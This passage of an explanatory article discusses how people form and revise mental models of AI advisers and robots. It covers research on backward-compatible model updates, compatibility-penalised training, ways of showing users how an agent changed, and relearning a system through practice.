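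Overall, the reports moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, but those that moved at all moved 95% as far. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju warn that the 95% figure does not prove people learn by the rule, because it includes only the cases in which they reacted. These results mean that Marta's robot should treat an unchanged rating after a failure as weak evidence that she learned nothing.

Researchers also measure such beliefs in very different ways. Soh and colleagues asked about trust, while Bansal and colleagues watched what people did with money at stake. In the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) argue that this variety makes results hard to compare. They also point out that someone who wrongly thinks a coding agent cannot read certain files may unintentionally let it send private data to another company.

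### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

Suppose Marvin's developers release a new version. The old one was right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but 8 of the original 80 are now wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that are still correct:

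$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}} = \frac{72}{80} = 0.9$$

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one. A score of 1 means that the update adds no errors.

The game's payoffs show why a score of 0.9 can still be a problem. Suppose a player knew exactly where the old version erred. They accepted 80 answers, checked 20 and earned 80 × 4 = 320 cents. If they keep the same habits after the update, they accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and earn

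$$72 \times 4 - 8 \times 16 = 160 \text{ cents}$$

Their earnings halve even though the adviser has improved. They would now earn more, 200 cents, if they ignored what they had learned and accepted all of the adviser's advice. If they learned the new pattern completely, they would earn 360 cents.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update with online workers who played 150 rounds with an adviser called Marvin. After 75 rounds, the update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin now erred on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and these teams did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to err on objects it had previously got right. Those teams' performance dropped and later levelled off, and they did worse than teams whose adviser never improved, because the players had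 to learn a new pattern of errors.

The score treats all errors alike, but an added error hurts the team only if the person would have relied on the AI in that case. In the researchers' medical example, a doctor has learned to trust a system's advice on elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors on those patients. The update would have done no harm if the new errors had affected only patients whose cases the doctor always reviewed. Bansal and colleagues separately define an update as "locally compatible" if it adds no errors where a particular user trusts the system. Developers can check this only if they know what that user believes about the system.

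Ordinary training does not ensure that updates are compatible. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for predicting hospital deaths, even though the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.68 to 0.77. That area measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not how many it classifies correctly. At that level of compatibility, the new model could have matched the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. Few products go from 200 examples to 5,000 in one update, and smaller updates may well be more compatible.

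Robots can change in the same way. Ordinary finetuning made Hong and colleagues' simulated robot better at a new job, but the robot stopped responding to instructions about how high to grip. Someone who had learned to rely on saying "grasp low" would find the robot harder to work with after the finetuning. The study did not include users who had to adjust to the change, so it is still unknown how quickly they would notice it.

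### Training an update to keep old successes

Bansal and colleagues' own remedy is to change how developers train the new version. Normally, training minimises a loss L, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They add a penalty for errors that the old version did not make:

$$L_c = L + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y]\, L$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the old version was right on this example and 0 otherwise, so each example the old version got right counts 1 + λ times. Suppose the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. With λ = 2, the loss rises to 1.53 if the old version was right and stays at 0.51 if it was wrong.

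In tests on the same three prediction problems, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy by progressively larger amounts. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the new version copied the old one's inaccurate confidence estimates.

People did better with compatible updates in the game, and the classifier tests showed that the penalty produces such updates. But the players used an adviser with hand-written errors, so the game did not test whether people do better with a model trained with the penalty.

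Different users rely on a system for different cases, so a single penalty may protect answers that some of them never use. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. In one test, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of 12.7%, but by 60.5% for a user labelled "wife" and 3.9% for one labelled "own child". These users were groups of records in a dataset, so the test is weak evidence of how much someone who has worked with a system for a year would benefit.

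### Announcing and showing a change

A developer who cannot avoid new errors in an update can at least tell people about them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people recover more slowly from an update if they do not understand what changed, a problem it calls update opacity. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared ways of showing people how an agent had changed. Their 280 participants watched a software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. After each round of corrections, the program picked a new version of the agent from a set of ready-made ones. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

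One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They compared the versions on the grid they had just corrected, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

The choice of grid mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the grid with the largest difference made the right choice for 72.7% of harmful updates, as judged by the agent's performance across 18 grids. People who saw the familiar grid made the right choice for 42.0%, which is below chance. An update can work well on the grid someone has just corrected and badly elsewhere. But people rated the familiar grid higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who asks users which demonstration they prefer could choose the wrong one.

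This is good evidence for showing people where a machine has changed, but it does not settle whether announcing an update without those details helps. People in the notice-only group could not refuse an update, so the study did not measure how well they judged one. Solomon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which telling users about an update helped to restore trust after failures. That trust would be misplaced if the new version were worse.

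The program also used the game's true scoring rule to find the most revealing grid, but a household robot would have to use its own estimate of Marta's priorities. If it had never learned that she dislikes noise, it would have no reason to show her that the new version is louder. The shopping robot avoided this problem because its signals about what it could not pick up depended only on its abilities.

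Written descriptions take less effort than demonstrations. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. For example, an update could come with the note "now drops wet glasses more often". Bansal and colleagues doubt that such notes will always be possible, because an update can change a classifier's errors in ways that nobody can summarise clearly. They also point out that frequent updates would mean constantly retraining busy users.

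The content of the description matters too. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote letters with an AI assistant. Those given an account of how the assistant works understood it better but left more errors in their letters. Knowing which glasses the robot drops would probably help Marta more than knowing how its new software plans a grip.

An agent that can talk could explain the change when it becomes relevant. However, Lindley and colleagues cite research in which language models did less than people to establish common ground in conversation, and seemed to assume they already had it. So the agent might not notice that Marta is still relying on what was true last week.

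### Practising again

The remaining remedy is to let people relearn the machine by using it. In the game, performance settled again after an incompatible update, so practice works, though players gave wrong answers while they relearned. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that practice also helps people recognise when a speech translation system has made a mistake. They relied mainly on surface cues, and did better if they knew some of the source language. This suggests a risk with updates, because a new version might produce smoother sentences without translating more accurately, which would remove the cues people had learned to use for spotting errors.

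Learning a robot's limits through practice can be expensive. A wrong answer from Marvin cost 16 cents, whereas Marta may lose a glass each time she discovers a new limit. She could start the updated robot on plastic cups, but Soh and colleagues' participants did not readily extend a success on an easy task to a harder one, and a robot that handles plastic well may still drop glass. She would eventually have to test it with a glass, preferably one she can do without.
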